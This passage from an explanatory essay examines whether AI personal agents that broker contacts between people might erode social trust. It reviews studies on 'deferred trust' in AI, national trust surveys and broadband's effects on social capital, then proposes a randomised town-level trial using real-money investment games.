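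These bots played for themselves and did not introduce or represent anyone, and the researchers did not test how selectors treated strangers after the game. But the results suggest two risks. If people mistake agents' good manners for the manners of the agents' owners, they may expect too much of strangers and be let down. If they know who is an agent, they may deal with people less often and so have fewer chances to find out whom they can trust.

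### Turning to AI out of distrust

People who already distrust others may also be more likely to use AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students 30 imaginary situations, such as wanting to take revenge on someone or to know when the light bulb was invented. For each, students chose whether to ask an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

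Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI chatbots 28% and peers 25%. They mostly chose chatbots for factual questions, but more often chose people for social and moral ones. In the three situations the researchers analysed most closely, students who said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

The link between students' trust in people and their choice of AI was weak. Given one student who chose AI and one who did not, the models would pick out the right one only 54% to 63% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate model did better, at 74%, in identifying the students who chose AI most often overall. The models also used students' age, income and other characteristics, so trust in people accounts for only part of their modest accuracy.

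The study can't show that distrust led students to choose AI. Relying on AI might have made them more distrustful, or something else, such as a bad experience with an adult, might have caused both. Students also chose a source of advice, which is different from deciding whether to take in a lodger.

If distrustful people are the first to sign up for agents, users will trust others less than non-users do, even if agents have no effect on trust.

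### What national surveys show so far

Social trust has recently fallen in several countries. The latest American figures, from Pew Research Center (2026), come from the version of the question that asks whether most people can or can't be trusted.

| Date of survey | Share saying most people can be trusted |
|---|---|
| February–March 2018 | 57% |
| November–December 2018 | 52% |
| March 2020 | 53% |
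| July–August 2021 | 59% |
| February 2025 | 55% |
| November 2025 | 46% |

The 9-point fall during 2025 came about ten months before Meta and OpenAI released their personal agents. The figure also fell by 5 points within 2018, when no such agents existed, and later recovered.

The timing is similar elsewhere. In Ireland, trust in most people fell between 2023 and 2025, according to official statistics reported in the Meath Chronicle's *Level of trust in most people down, figures show* (2026). The Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) reports that trust was at its lowest this decade in a June 2026 poll of more than 3,500 adults. Gallup has newer American figures, but for a different question. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 51% trust the American people's democratic judgement,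 down from 54% in 2024.

Too few people use AI heavily for national averages to show much yet. AP-NORC (2026) found that 11% of American adults used a chatbot daily, up from 6% in 2024, and presumably fewer have an agent that deals with other people for them. If all of that 11% had such agents, and having one made each of them 10 percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted, the national figure would fall by only 1.1 points. A drop that small would be impossible to pick out among swings of 5 to 9 points. Agents could also affect the people who receive their messages, which would make the total effect larger but no easier to separate from the effects of politics or the economy.

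### What broadband did to trust

Researchers have had more time to study earlier technologies. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) used the layout of Britain's telephone network to study broadband's effects on social capital. Broadband ran over old copper wires and slowed with distance from the local telephone exchange. The network dated from the 1930s, when distance didn't affect call quality. Whether a household got fast internet in the 2000s therefore depended partly on how far it was from an exchange whose location was chosen long before the internet existed.

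Geraci and colleagues followed the same people from before broadband spread until 2017. Living 1.8 kilometres nearer the telephone exchange made people 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations, a fall of about 1.3 percentage points from an average of 28%. Participation in political parties fell by 19%, though fewer than 3% of people took part to begin with. The study found no significant effect on how often people met friends or talked to neighbours.

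There was no significant effect on social trust either. About 38% of people said that most people can be trusted. Living 1.8 kilometres nearer the exchange was associated with a rise of 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 1.4.

The evidence that broadband left trust unchanged is weaker than it looks, because distance had little effect on who had broadband. Living 1.8 kilometres nearer raised the share of people who reported having it by only about 0.9 percentage points. Even if broadband had greatly changed those few people's trust, the average would hardly have moved. People near the exchange also had faster connections, so distance probably affected more people than that, but the study could still have missed a real effect. The trust data also stop in 2008, before most people in Britain used social media.

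In a similar study of East Germany, which Geraci and colleagues describe, Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) also found that internet use had no significant effect on social capital, a broad term for social ties, civic participation and trust. The study covered 1999 to 2009 and made use of the fact that, in some areas, the telephone company had installed glass-fibre cables that later turned out not to work with the usual kind of broadband.

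Geraci and colleagues suggest that people inherit much of their trust from their families and that experience changes it only a little. If so, AI brokers might change how people meet and talk years before surveys of social trust show any effect. But people in Kuwabara's experiments treated strangers differently after only a few days, so games with real money may detect effects that surveys miss.

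### A staggered release

Agents don't depend on copper wires, so researchers may not get another natural experiment like Britain's. An operator could create the same conditions by releasing a personal agent in randomly chosen towns a year before the others.

The trial should compare whole towns with each other rather than users with non-users, because distrustful people may be the first to sign up. Comparing towns would also capture effects on people like Tom, who might have no agent of his own but get messages from Ines's agent.

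Every few months, a random sample of residents would play the investment game for real money with strangers from far away who did not use the service. They would play without a broker, ratings or messages. Each resident would play both roles, to measure trustworthiness as well as trust. Those who had met someone through the agent would also play with that person.

| Trust in people met through the agent | Trust in strangers outside the service | Likely explanation |
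|---|---|---|
| High | Higher than in towns without the agent | Good experiences carry over to other people |
| High | The same | People trust the broker's protection, or only those they have met |
| High | Lower | The broker works like Kuwabara's contract |
| Low | The same | People distrust agents' messages but not people in general |
| Low | Lower | Distrust of agents has spread to people in general |

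To detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in trust, half the effect of a conversation in Germany Talks, the researchers would need about 1,570 people with the agent and as many without, if everyone's answers were independent. But people in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 50 players per town, and 2% of the variation in trust coming from differences between towns, they would need about 3,110 people in each group, or about 63 towns with the agent and 63 without.

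The operator could also vary the protection, using public ratings in some towns and private scores with automatic bans in others. If residents trusted outside strangers more in the towns with public ratings, Kuwabara's finding would hold for AI brokers too, and operators would know which to choose. The trial would have to begin before agents become common, while there are still enough towns without them to compare.
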